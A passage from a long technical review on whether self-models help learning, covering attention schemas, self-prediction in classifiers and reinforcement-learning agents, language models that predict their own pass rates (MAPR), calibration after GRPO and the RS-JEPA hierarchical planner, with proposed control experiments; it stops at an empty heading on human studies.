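Two useful controls would be a standard transformer with doubled attention scores and a transformer with the same codebook attached to its image features instead of its attention. If either learned as fast as ASAC, modeling attention would not be needed to explain the gain.

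ASAC's gains and Farrell and colleagues' null results don't strictly conflict. Farrell and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit, and they trained on 1,912 images at a time, while most of ASAC's datasets had at least 50,000. But Farrell and colleagues explicitly trained their networks to predict their own attention, and the networks still didn't clearly improve at recognizing objects. This makes it more likely that ASAC's gains come from compression, sharpening or tuning than from self-modeling.

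### Have other groups repeated the results?

No one seems to have independently replicated any of these experiments. In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, a 2026 position paper, Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues state that attention schemas have "consistently" improved performance on cooperative tasks. They cite four studies, but two of them, by Wilterson and Graziano and by Piefke and colleagues, used the catching game, which has only one player. The other two are *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* and the experiments by Farrell and colleagues, who borrowed their architecture from that paper.

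The research groups are also closely connected. Dianbo Liu worked on both the GhostRun experiments and ASAC. Guido Manzi, a coauthor of ASAC, has published with Graziano, according to the publication list in CORDIS's *Improving social competences of virtual agents through artificial consciousness*. The list is from ASTOUND, a European project to build chatbots with attention schemas, which received €3.3 million from the EU. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes the project's first experiments with transformers as promising but in need of more work. The European Innovation Council's later account, *ASTOUND*, describes an assistant for complex documents and a museum guide, but does not report measuring whether a schema improved either one.

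### Predicting attention in large language models

Some large language models now contain a component that resembles an attention schema, although its developers don't call it one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced a "lightning indexer", a small network that scores all the earlier tokens and selects which ones the main attention can use. The language models GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 use the same mechanism (*Multi-layer Indexer*, 2026).

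The indexer learns by predicting the model's own attention. In *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), the developers first freeze the language model and train the indexer to match its attention weights, summed across all heads. They then train both together, with the indexer restricting attention to the tokens it scores highest. Like the recurrent network in GhostRun, the indexer both predicts attention and masks it.

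The indexer is meant to save computation. The main attention uses only 2,048 tokens at a time, which is one in 64 when the text is 131,072 tokens long, but the indexer still has to scan every token. *Multi-layer Indexer* finds that at about that length, the scan accounts for two-thirds of the attention-related computation in each layer. A model of attention can save computation only if it needs much less of it than the attention it predicts.

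This success doesn't show that a schema makes learning faster, because DeepSeek added the indexer to a model that had already learned to use language. *IndexCache* (2026) also explains that the prediction error adjusts only the indexer. Nothing directly trains the language model to make its attention easier to predict, which is the effect that Farrell and colleagues think made their networks better partners. Developers could test that idea by using the prediction error to train the whole model, then comparing how much text each version needs to reach the same performance.

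## What changes when a network learns to predict its own internal states?

DeepSeek's indexer learns to predict attention, but its errors don't change the attention it predicts. Premakumar and colleagues trained small image and text classifiers to predict their own hidden activations. The prediction error trains the whole network, so it also changes the activations being predicted. They hypothesized that such a network would learn to make itself simpler, but did not predict that it would classify better.

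### Two ways to reduce the error

Each network has one output per class, plus extra outputs that predict the activations in a hidden layer. The loss is

L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) ‖â − a‖².

L_c is the classification error, a is the list of n hidden activations, and â is the list of predictions for those activations. The constants w_c and w_s set how much classification and self-prediction count, and training on both gives the network an explicit self-model.

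When a network learns to predict its own activations, the targets depend on the same weights that training adjusts, whereas in most prediction tasks the target is fixed. If a unit's activation is 5 and the prediction is 3, the squared error is 4. Raising the prediction and lowering the activation reduce the error equally fast, and gradient descent pushes toward both at once. Activations that hardly vary are easy to predict, so training should favor simpler activations as long as they still distinguish the classes. Discouraging needless complexity in this way is a form of regularization.

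### How to measure simplicity

Premakumar and colleagues used two measures of complexity, one of which is the spread (standard deviation) of the weights in the final layer. When most of these weights are close to zero, many hidden units barely affect the output, so the network effectively has fewer parameters.

The other is the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which measures how precisely training has to set the weights. If we pick weights at random near a solution, the chance that their loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the RLCT. For example, if the loss near its minimum is w₁² + w₂², both weights matter and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight can take any value and λ is 1/2. A lower RLCT therefore means fewer effective parameters.

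The team removed the self-modeling outputs before taking either measurement, so the networks they compared had the same structure. They trained each version ten times.

| Task | Spread of final weights | RLCT | Accuracy on unseen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Narrower | Lower | About the same, except in small networks with heavily weighted self-models |
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) | Narrower | Lower | No improvement |
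| Movie reviews (IMDB) | Narrower | Lower | Slightly better |

Increasing the weight on self-modeling usually lowered the RLCT further. But on MNIST, networks with only 64 or 128 hidden units failed to learn the digits properly when that weight was 20 or 50. Part of the reason may be that the self-modeling loss is divided by the number of hidden units, so a given weight has eight times as much effect on each unit in a layer of 64 as in a layer of 512. That can't be the whole explanation, because networks with 256 units still learned the digits at a weight of 50, which is more weight per unit than in the 128-unit networks that failed at 20.

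The decline in RLCT may be partly an artifact of how it was estimated. Nobody can calculate the RLCT exactly for networks like these, so the team let the weights drift randomly from their trained values and measured how much the classification loss rose. This works if training ended at a minimum of the classification loss, but the self-modeling networks were trained to minimize the sum of two losses. Some random changes to their weights could therefore lower the classification loss, which would make the estimated RLCT too low. This bias would probably grow as the self-modeling loss was weighted more heavily. Premakumar and colleagues recognize the problem in the networks that failed to learn, and a milder version could affect the others.

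### When copying is enough

In the MNIST network, the final layer has to predict the hidden layer that it reads, so it can solve the task by copying. Suppose there are two hidden units, with activations of 3 and 1. The final layer calculates

â = Wa + b,

where W is a grid of weights and b is a list of constants. If each prediction gives a weight of 1 to its own unit and 0 to the other, and b is zero, the predictions are 3 and 1. For an image that produces activations of 0 and 7, they are 0 and 7. The error is zero for every image, however complicated the hidden layer is. With no error, the self-modeling task also puts no pressure on the activations to become simpler.

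Any simplification must therefore come from imperfect copying. In a blog post about the experiment, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the team reports that the weights move toward perfect copying but don't reach it. In reply to a comment, they rewrite the squared error as

‖Ea + b‖²,

where E is the difference between W and perfect copying. Better copying reduces E, but the network can also reduce the error by shrinking a. Suppose the copying weights are 0.9 instead of 1. Activations of 3 and 1 then give predictions of 2.7 and 0.9, and the squared errors add up to 0.10. Halving both activations cuts the total to 0.025, although the network has learned nothing more about itself.

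The commenter had raised an extreme case of this, in which a network could always guess zero and learn to keep its activations small. That would be an indirect form of activation regularization, a standard penalty on large activations. The researchers replied that their loss also depends on how the activations vary together. They agreed that comparing the two methods was a good idea, but the paper doesn't do so.

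Shrinking activations would also make the spread of the final weights hard to interpret. If the activations halve, the weights that turn them into class scores must double to keep the scores the same, which would widen the spread. But smaller activations also produce smaller updates to those weights, so the weights might grow less during training. The scores would be lower, but if they all fell in proportion, the predicted class would stay the same. A narrower spread could therefore mean the network is less confident, not that its solution is simpler.

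Some evidence suggests that the effect doesn't depend on this shortcut. The CIFAR-10 network also had to predict the input to its hidden layer, which its final layer doesn't receive directly, and its complexity still fell. The blog post reports similar effects when networks predicted earlier layers. But a penalty on large activations could have simplified these networks too.

To test whether self-modeling makes a network simpler, researchers could train one network to predict its own activations and another to predict those of a separate, frozen network that sees the same images. A third could make no predictions and instead have a penalty that shrinks its activations by the same amount. If the first network ended up simpler than the other two, self-modeling would explain the difference.

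### Does simpler mean better?

A network with fewer effective parameters has less room to memorize its training examples, so it should generalize better. Accuracy on unseen examples, which tests this directly, improved only on the movie reviews. Any sort of regularization would probably have helped that network the most, because its word representations alone contained about 6.4 million weights and it made 500 passes through a training set of only 25,000 reviews. The MNIST networks were already close to 100% accurate. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on randomly rotated, shifted and mirrored photographs, which also discourages memorization.

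Premakumar and colleagues report accuracy only at the end of training, so their experiment doesn't show whether self-modeling speeds up learning. A second task could even slow learning if the two tasks require conflicting changes to the weights. A more informative experiment would count the labeled examples each version needs to reach, say, 90% accuracy. Premakumar and colleagues expect the benefits to appear mainly in cooperation, where a simpler network should be easier for its partners to predict.

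### Predicting future internal states

In reinforcement learning, a related method called SPR has clearly improved sample efficiency. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) added self-prediction to a modified version of the Rainbow agent that van Hasselt and colleagues had tuned to learn from little data.

An encoder turns each screen into a list of numbers, called a latent code. A transition model takes the current code and the next action and predicts the next code. It then repeats this with its own predictions until it is five steps ahead. The SPR loss is

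L_SPR = −Σ cos(ŷ_k, y_k), for k = 1 to 5,

where ŷ_k and y_k are the predicted and actual codes k steps ahead, after both have passed through some further layers. The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The agent minimizes L_RL + 2L_SPR, where L_RL is Rainbow's usual loss.

Unlike Premakumar's networks, this agent can't reduce its error by adjusting the targets directly, because Schwarzer and colleagues block the gradient from reaching them. Otherwise the encoder could make prediction perfect by giving every screen the same code, which would be useless. The cosine also doesn't depend on the length of the codes, so halving every number in them doesn't reduce the error.

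The table shows scores on Atari 100k, scaled so that random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1. All the agents trained on randomly shifted and recolored screens.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow without self-prediction | 0.480 | 0.346 |
| Predicts the code for the current screen | 0.507 | 0.271 |
| Predicts one step ahead | 0.570 | 0.301 |
| Predicts five steps ahead (SPR) | 0.704 | 0.415 |
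| SPR with squared error instead of the cosine | 0.047 | 0.040 |

SPR scored 47% higher than the matched Rainbow agent on average. The version that predicts the encoding of the current screen, which is the closest to Premakumar's method, did little or no better than Rainbow. Most of the benefit seems to come from predicting how the game will change.

Self-prediction can fail badly. In the last row, the agent trained with squared error played hardly better than at random. When Schwarzer and colleagues kept the cosine loss but let the gradient reach the targets, the median score fell to 0.278. Premakumar and colleagues use squared error and also let the gradient reach the targets, but the need to classify digits presumably stopped most of their networks from making all their activations the same. The small networks that failed may have done this, but the paper doesn't report the activations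 needed to confirm it.

Later agents have also benefited from predicting their own codes. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) added SPR to agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience. SPR greatly improved one agent's sample efficiency on three collections of games, and another's on most Atari games. In *Simple, Good, Fast*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2025) built a world model that learns partly by predicting its next code. Without that prediction task, the model did much worse on most of the five games they tested.

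In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined five-step self-prediction with prediction of the next camera image. They tested this on 28 simulated control tasks with five seeds each.

| Agent | Average score out of 1,000 | Average score relative to DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both predictions | 626 | 5.05 |
| Without image prediction | 615 | 4.29 |
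| Without self-prediction | 608 | 2.62 |

Self-prediction seems to have nearly doubled performance on the relative scale but raised the raw score by only 3%. The two figures differ so much because DrQ-v2 scored almost nothing on the hardest tasks. On one walking task, the full agent scored 15 points to DrQ-v2's 2, a large relative gain even though neither could really walk. Removing self-prediction lowered performance more than removing image prediction did. However, self-prediction covered five steps ahead and image prediction only one, so the longer horizon could explain why.

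### Does the agent predict itself or the game?

These agents predict their own internal states, so they have self-models by Premakumar's definition. But those states encode what is on the screen, so in practice SPR's transition model is mostly a world model that makes its predictions in the agent's own encoding. To predict its encoding five steps ahead in *Breakout*, an agent has to predict where the ball and paddle will be. It doesn't have to predict its own decisions, because SPR gives the transition model the actions that the agent took in between.

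A world model of this kind can still include the agent's body. Liu and colleagues froze their trained networks and used simple linear predictors to estimate the simulated body's true state from the codes. The estimates tended to be more accurate for agents trained with self-prediction than for those trained with image prediction. But in tasks such as walking, most of what the agent has to predict is its own body.

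*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) tested something closer to a model of the agent itself. A small agent had to find food and avoid predators in a one-dimensional world. Its self-model predicted the agent's hidden states five steps ahead without receiving the actions the agent would take, so it had to anticipate the agent's behavior to be accurate. Xie added it along with two other self-monitoring modules, for confidence and a sense of time. The table shows the average amount of food eaten per death over 20 seeds.

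| Agent | Standard world, 10,000 steps | Changing world, 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No self-monitoring | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| Self-monitoring as auxiliary tasks | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Same modules, trained on random targets | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Larger network without modules | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| Self-monitoring guides decisions | Not tested | 1.08 |

No version was significantly better than the agent without self-monitoring. The last row shows a version in which the part of the network that chooses actions received the predicted hidden states directly. This agent did better than the one with auxiliary tasks alone (p = 0.06), but not clearly better than the one with no self-monitoring (p = 0.67). Xie points out that the modules calculate their outputs from hidden states the agent already has, so they give it no new information.

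This is one result from a small agent in a simple world. The agent also learned to predict its next observation, which may have left little for self-prediction to add. But the contrast with SPR is suggestive. Self-prediction helped in SPR, where the agent had to learn how its actions change the game, but not here, where the agent also had to anticipate its own behavior.

Some newer methods fall between the two. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes one called TD-JEPA, whose predictions depend on the policy the agent is following, so they have to reflect how the agent tends to act as well as how the world responds.

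The frozen-network test would also work here. An agent could learn to predict the codes that a different agent's frozen encoder produces for the same future screens. These codes would contain much the same information about the game but wouldn't be the agent's own. If the agent learned as fast as it does when predicting its own codes, the benefit would come from predicting the future, regardless of whose codes it predicted.

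### Experimenting on a network's own structure

A self-model can also describe what would happen if part of the network changed. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) calls his approach self-interventional learning. The system disables some of a network's parts, records how much the output changes, and trains a self-model on the results. The self-model then predicts the effects of untried changes. Bongard's robot inferred its own shape in a similar way, by moving and sensing what happened.

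The effect of disabling two parts is harder to predict than the effect of disabling one, because one part can be a backup for the other. Suppose disabling either part alone changes the output by 0.01, but disabling both changes it by 0.30. Tomaszewski measures the interaction as the joint effect minus the two separate effects, which here is 0.28. A large positive value means each part can compensate for the loss of the other.

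For most tests, Tomaszewski built a network of 24 parts whose roles he knew but didn't give to the self-model. The system disabled each part alone, then some of the 276 possible pairs. As the number of pairs it tried rose from 4 to 56, the average error on untested pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015. When Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the pairs before training, the error was five times as high, so the self-model had learned which changes caused which effects. But choosing pairs that looked informative worked no better than choosing them at random, unlike in Bongard's experiment.

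Tomaszewski then used the self-model to choose which of six pairs of parts could be disabled with the least effect on the output. A simpler rule added up the measured effects of disabling each part alone. In the table, a score of 0 means always choosing the best pair, and 1 means always choosing the worst. Choosing at random scored 0.38.

| Type of decision | Adding separate effects | Learned self-model |
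|---|---|---|
| Some parts are backups for each other | 0.329 | 0.012 |
| Some parts work only in combination | 0.522 | 0.561 |
| Ordinary pairs | 0.006 | 0.211 |
| All decisions | 0.286 | 0.261 |

The self-model recognized backups almost perfectly but did much worse than addition on ordinary pairs. Overall, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

The network did not learn its own task any faster in these tests, because it was a fixed circuit. The self-model was a separate set of decision trees fitted to the experimental results, so "learning by experimenting on itself" describes the network together with the software around it.

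Tomaszewski also tried the approach on trained image classifiers, using a self-model to decide which parts to duplicate as protection against damage. The baseline chose only among duplications the system had tried, with the same number of trials. On pictures of clothing, the self-model's choices left the damaged network 0.55 percentage points more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was only 0.03 points across 82 seeds, indistinguishable from zero. Dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off units during training, beat the self-model there by 4.4 points.

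## Does learning speed up when an agent can predict its own errors and limits?

Tomaszewski's self-model predicted what would happen if part of a network failed. A competence model predicts how well the whole agent will do, such as the chance that a robot arm will catch a particular throw. The agent can use these predictions to choose what to practice. Suppose the arm catches 99% of gentle throws, half of medium ones and no fast ones. It has little left to learn from gentle throws, and it can't learn from fast ones because they never earn a reward. If the arm can predict these success rates, it can spend its time on medium throws.

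Engineers usually decide how an AI system learns and what data it trains on. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that an autonomous learner would need its own controller to switch between ways of learning in response to internal signals. They have only proposed this controller, but other researchers have built agents that choose their training data by predicting their own performance.

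### Seeking out errors

In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put a simulated agent in a room with one or two objects and gave it no task. The agent saw through a camera and could turn, move, and push objects within two meters. Its world model inferred each action from the images before and after it. A separate self-model used the last two images and a possible next action to predict how large the world model's errors would be over the following steps.

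At each step, the agent used the self-model to score 1,000 random actions, then chose one with probability

p(a) ∝ exp(β σ(a)),

where σ(a) is the total error predicted after action a, and β sets how strongly the agent favors large errors. It therefore tended to do whatever its world model was likely to get wrong, which should produce the data that the world model most needs.

The agent first learned to predict the effects of its own movement. Its world model still made large errors around objects, so the agent began to approach and push them. With two objects and a self-model that predicted 40 steps ahead, the agent learned to gather them and push both. The table compares the one-object agent with another that had the same world model but acted at random.

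| Measure | Random actions | Actions chosen with the self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Time with an object in view and within reach | 0.4% | 61.1% |
| Own forward movement inferred correctly, no object in reach | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Force on an object inferred correctly | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| Average error in locating an object | 5.9 pixels | 4.4 pixels |
| Objects recognized, from 16 shapes | 12.3% | 28.5% |

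The last two rows come from simple predictors that the researchers fitted to each agent's visual features. The self-model agent learned more about objects and forgot almost nothing about its own movement. But the random agent hardly ever met an object, so any rule that led an agent to objects might have helped as much. Haber and colleagues did not test such a rule, or an agent that received the world model's errors as an ordinary reward, which would have encouraged the same behavior without a self-model.

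The researchers also made the self-model's task easier in the one-object experiments. It only had to predict whether the error would exceed a threshold, which they had tuned to encourage attention to objects. The threshold lay above nearly all errors about the agent's own movement and below nearly all errors about objects.

### Errors that practice can't remove

An agent that seeks errors can get stuck on things it can never predict, which researchers call the white-noise problem. For example, if the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard it presses, so the images contain no information about the force. The world model therefore keeps making errors, and the agent has a reason to keep pressing. To reduce the problem, Haber and colleagues tried a second world model that predicted compressed features of the next image, but they couldn't tell whether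 this fully worked. The agent using this model recognized only 18.7% of the objects.

Some researchers suggest rewarding an agent for learning progress instead of error. Suppose the agent's error on one activity stays at 10 however much it practices, while its error on another has fallen from 6 to 4. An agent rewarded for error would choose the first activity, while one rewarded for progress would choose the second.

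Progress is hard to measure when there are many possible goals, because the agent can't keep retesting itself on all of them. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, had a language model agent estimate its progress while it learned to achieve goals in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. They trained a second copy of the agent's language model to read a goal and predict the agent's current chance of achieving it. Progress on goal g is

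|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|,

where C_now is the current estimate and C_earlier comes from an older saved version of the predictor. The absolute value means that forgetting counts as well as improvement, so the agent returns to goals it is starting to fail. Since the language model represents similar goals in similar ways, the result of one attempt also updates the predictions for related goals.

With MAGELLAN, the agent mastered every goal. The alternative methods also chose goals by learning progress, but they measured it separately for each goal, using the agent's results in practice or in regular tests. With those methods, the agent didn't master every goal unless experts had sorted the goals into related groups. The comparison shows that the agent learns more when it can estimate its competence well, but the estimate may not have to come from a copy of the agent's own network. An unrelated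 language model might have predicted the results just as well.

### A language model that predicts its own results

Developers often train language models to reason with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. For a math problem, the model might write 16 solutions and receive a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. GRPO gives attempt i the score

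A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

If p is the model's chance of solving the problem on any one attempt, the probability of learning nothing is

p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶.

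At a pass rate of 0.98, this is about 72%. At 0.9 it is about 19%, and at 0.5 it is 1 in 32,768. A model that could predict its pass rate could skip the easiest and hardest problems before writing any solutions.

Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Meta-Awareness Enhances Reasoning Models*, trained language models to predict their own errors and limits. They called the method MASA in 2025 and renamed it MAPR in the June 2026 revision. The model receives each problem twice, once with instructions to solve it and once with instructions to predict how its solutions will turn out. It earns a reward for each of three predictions.

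| Prediction | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pass rate, to the nearest eighth | 0.01 raised to the power of the difference between the predicted and actual rates |
| Length of the solution | 1 if the prediction lies between the shortest and longest correct solutions, otherwise 0 |
| Mathematical concepts it will use | The share of the predicted concepts that appear in more correct solutions than wrong ones |

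An exact prediction of the pass rate gets a reward of 1, an error of one-eighth gets 0.56, and an error of one-half gets 0.1. Concepts named in the problem don't count, so the model can't get a reward by copying them. The average of the three rewards is used only to train the predictions, and solutions get a separate reward for being correct. But a single network produces both, so learning to predict can also change how the model solves problems.

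A faster version, MAPR-efficient, uses the predictions to save computation. After 80 training steps, it starts predicting before it writes any solutions. If the predicted pass rate is consistently 0 or 1, it skips the problem. It also cuts off solutions that run well past the predicted length, because these are usually wrong. The 2025 version set the limit at twice the predicted length.

Making the predictions takes computation. For each problem, the model makes eight predictions averaging 2,293 tokens each, or about 18,000 tokens, and writes 16 solutions averaging 6,251 tokens each, or about 100,000. It therefore has to skip at least 18% of problems for skipping alone to save tokens.

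MAPR-efficient reached the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO in 22% less training time. Full MAPR, which attempts every problem, ended up more accurate than GRPO. The revised paper reports average relative gains on six math benchmarks of 13.0% for the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, 8.7% for the one with 8 billion and 6.6% for the one with 14 billion. The 13.0% figure doesn't match the paper's averages, which rise from 42.5 to 49.5, a gain of 16.5%. The 2025 version reported smaller gains of 6.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.5% for the largest.

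The benefit was much smaller outside mathematics. On tests of logic, science and coding, the largest model's average scores rose by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

### Prediction or filtering?

Filtering can't explain the gains in accuracy, because full MAPR doesn't filter. Skipping problems and cutting off long solutions sped up training but slightly lowered accuracy.

Filtering can improve accuracy in other circumstances. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards problems on which every attempt has the same result, but only after the model has written all the solutions. The table shows the average of the six benchmark scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. (For the last row, the paper gives an average of 55.0, but the six scores average 55.9.)

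| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.2 |
| DAPO | 53.3 |
| GRPO, with concepts from the MAPR model as hints | 54.1 |
| MAPR | 55.7 |
| MAPR, with its own concepts as hints | 55.7 |
| DAPO and MAPR together | 55.9 |

DAPO scored 2.1 points higher than GRPO. Filtering may explain part of that difference, but the two algorithms also differ in other ways. MAPR gained 4.5 points without filtering, and adding it to DAPO raised the score by 2.6 points, so self-prediction training seems to have a benefit that filtering doesn't provide.

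The third row suggests that MAPR may help largely by teaching the model which concepts a problem needs, which is knowledge about mathematics more than about the model itself. When Kim and colleagues gave the GRPO model hints from the MAPR model about which concepts to use, it closed 2.8 points of the 4.5-point gap without having learned to predict anything about itself. However, the researchers picked concepts with high reward scores, and calculating those scores requires knowing which solutions were correct. If they did this for the test problems, the hints could have given away some information about the answers.

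Training with all three predictions worked better overall than training with any one of them. But changing the 0.01 in the pass-rate reward to 0.005 removed most of the smallest model's gain, lowering its average from 49.5 to 43.7, compared with 42.5 for GRPO. The change has little effect on the reward itself, which falls only from 0.56 to 0.52 for an error of one-eighth. Either the smallest model is surprisingly sensitive to this setting or its results vary a lot from run to run.

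To test whether it matters that the predictions are about the model itself, researchers could train it to predict another model's pass rate, solution lengths and concepts on the same problems.

Other researchers have shown that filtering doesn't need a self-model. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) describes a simple statistical estimator that tracks each problem's pass rate from earlier attempts, without querying the language model, and picks problems with rates near 0.5. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a small separate network that learns to predict difficulty within a few training steps and can generalize across problems. *ThinkPrior* (2026) starts from a different language model's success rates and adjusts them during training, which wasted fewer attempts and reached about the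 same final performance.

In each case, information about the agent's competence helps to choose its training data, but it is held outside the agent. Aiming for a pass rate of 0.5 also has a version of the white-noise problem. If a model can only guess the answer to a true-or-false question, its pass rate will stay near 0.5, and the filter will keep choosing that question even though the model may learn nothing from it. A filter based on learning progress would eventually drop the question.

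### Overconfidence after reinforcement learning

A competence model can select good training data only if its predictions are accurate, and ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't ensure that. Kim and colleagues found that GRPO left their model overconfident about its pass rate. If such a model filtered its own training problems, it would skip those it wrongly predicted it would solve every time.

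GRPO can also make a model surer of its wrong answers. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the words it wrote. During training, the model became more accurate, but its confidence rose for wrong solutions as well as right ones. The paper attributes this partly to GRPO giving every token in a solution the same credit.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced another kind of overconfidence to a step in the GRPO algorithm that divides scores by their standard deviation. Their models predicted the results of biological experiments and other events that depend partly on chance. Models trained with GRPO gave probabilities that were too extreme, while those trained with PPO or a third algorithm were well calibrated, meaning that events they rated 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. Without the division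 step, models trained with GRPO were calibrated too. These models were predicting events in the world rather than their own ability, so the same change might not fix overconfidence about pass rates.

A more direct remedy is to reward accurate confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent states at each step how likely it is to succeed, and its reward depends on both the result and the accuracy of that estimate. The method uses a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to an agent that states the true probability. With squared error, for example, if the real chance of success is 0.7, the agent's expected penalty is 0.21 if it says 0.7 and 0.30 if it says 1.

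But a model can learn to make good predictions without learning to recognize its mistakes. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten language models to predict how likely they were to answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. Training raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73, even though the test questions covered different topics from those in training.

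On questions unlike those in training, however, the predictions mostly tracked how consistently the model would choose the same answer. One model's predictions on medical questions correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It was often highly confident when it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions were more like the training questions, its predictions correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy.

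This limitation may do little harm to a filter like MAPR's, because if a model always gives the same answer to a problem, right or wrong, it learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. The limitation matters more when the agent is choosing what to study, because its confident mistakes are among the things it most needs to find. Yax and colleagues did not test whether the predictions helped the models learn, and after being trained to make these predictions, the adapted models could no longer answer the questions.

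### Predicting where a plan will end up

An agent can also use a competence model to make plans it can carry out. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) worked with robots that plan using a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a world model that predicts encoded features of future images instead of the images themselves. The planner searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal, but the search is reliable only a few steps ahead.

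The usual way to plan further ahead is to add an upper level that sets subgoals for a lower-level planner. If the upper level uses a world model, it may set subgoals that the lower level can't reach. Suppose a robot has to open a drawer that is blocked by a cup. The upper level might choose an open drawer as the next subgoal, and the lower level would then keep pulling the drawer against the cup.

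In the recursive planner, called RS-JEPA, the upper level instead has a self-model,

ẑ′ = P(z, g, k),

which predicts the state ẑ′ that the planner below level k will actually reach if it starts in state z and pursues subgoal g. For the blocked drawer, the self-model should predict that the drawer will stay shut. The upper level can then look for a subgoal that the lower level can achieve and that leads toward the goal, such as moving the cup. Further levels use the same network to predict where the level below them will end up.

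RS-JEPA's self-model first trains on demonstrations. Every demonstration reaches its goal, so the self-model learns to predict that the planner will always reach its goal too. This makes subgoals seem unnecessary, even for a distant final goal. At this stage, RS-JEPA had an 11.5% success rate on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, about the same as a planner with no upper levels.

The robot then attempts tasks, records where each plan leads, and retrains the self-model on the results. When it misses a subgoal, it treats the place it reached as the subgoal, so failed attempts also show what it can reach. After five rounds of about 2,000 attempts each, the distance at which it succeeded half the time had grown from 27 steps to 179.

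He and colleagues prove that with a perfect world model, a perfect self-model and an exact search, the planner can reach any goal within

H × Mᴷ

steps, where H is the number of actions the lowest level plans at once, M is the number of subgoals per plan, and K is the number of upper levels. With their settings of 8, 3 and 3, this is 216 steps. In practice, each level multiplied the reach by about 1.9 instead of 3, because longer plans fail more often. The table shows results on LIBERO-Long, including versions of RS-JEPA with one part changed.

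| Planner | Success | Model evaluations per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No upper levels (V-JEPA 2-AC) | 11.6% | 25,600 |
| Best competing planner (Metro-WM) | 37.2% | 3,070 |
| RS-JEPA with a world model in place of the self-model | 27.4% | 1,615 |
| RS-JEPA trained on imagined results | 31.3% | 1,448 |
| RS-JEPA without learned starting guesses | 50.4% | 3,902 |
| RS-JEPA | 50.7% | 1,432 |

RS-JEPA needed about 18 times fewer evaluations than V-JEPA 2-AC and succeeded far more often. When the researchers reduced RS-JEPA's search until the two had equal success, it needed about 44 times fewer. Much of this saving comes from a separate network that supplies promising subgoals to start the search. Without that network, RS-JEPA needed 2.7 times as many evaluations to succeed about as often.

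These figures measure the computation needed to make a decision, not to learn. But the comparisons of success are relevant to learning, because every planner had the same number of practice attempts. RS-JEPA learned to do more with that practice, using about 200 GPU-hours for each set of tasks.

Most experiments on self-models lack a control like the version that replaced the self-model with a world model. That version had the same search budget, the same number of practice rounds and its own learned starting guesses, but it predicted how the world would change instead of where the planner would end up. The 23-point difference in success is therefore good evidence that predicting the agent's own results helped. Real attempts were also important because planning tends to select actions whose results the model overestimates, and a self-model trained on imagined results gets no data on how far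 real results fall short.

The self-model must still encode a good deal about the world, since it has to take the cup into account to predict that the robot will get stuck. One test on a real robot changed only the robot's abilities. The researchers halved how far it could move in one action and gave every planner two more rounds of practice at inserting a peg into a hole. RS-JEPA then succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 5 for H-JEPA, another hierarchical planner, and 3 for Metro-WM. With so few trials, the gap between RS-JEPA and H-JEPA could be due to chance. The competing planners' upper levels had also trained on demonstrations instead of the robot's own attempts, so some of RS-JEPA's advantage may come from better data.

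The self-model helped most on long tasks. On LIBERO-Object, where the tasks need little breaking down into subgoals, Metro-WM slightly outperformed RS-JEPA, with a success rate of 63.4% compared with 62.3%.

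## What do experiments on people show?

Researchers study people's models of their own bodies, attention and abilities by disrupting a model or giving it misleading information, then seeing what the person does worse. As with artificial agents, these experiments are better evidence about what the model does than about whether it helped the person learn.

### Attention without awareness

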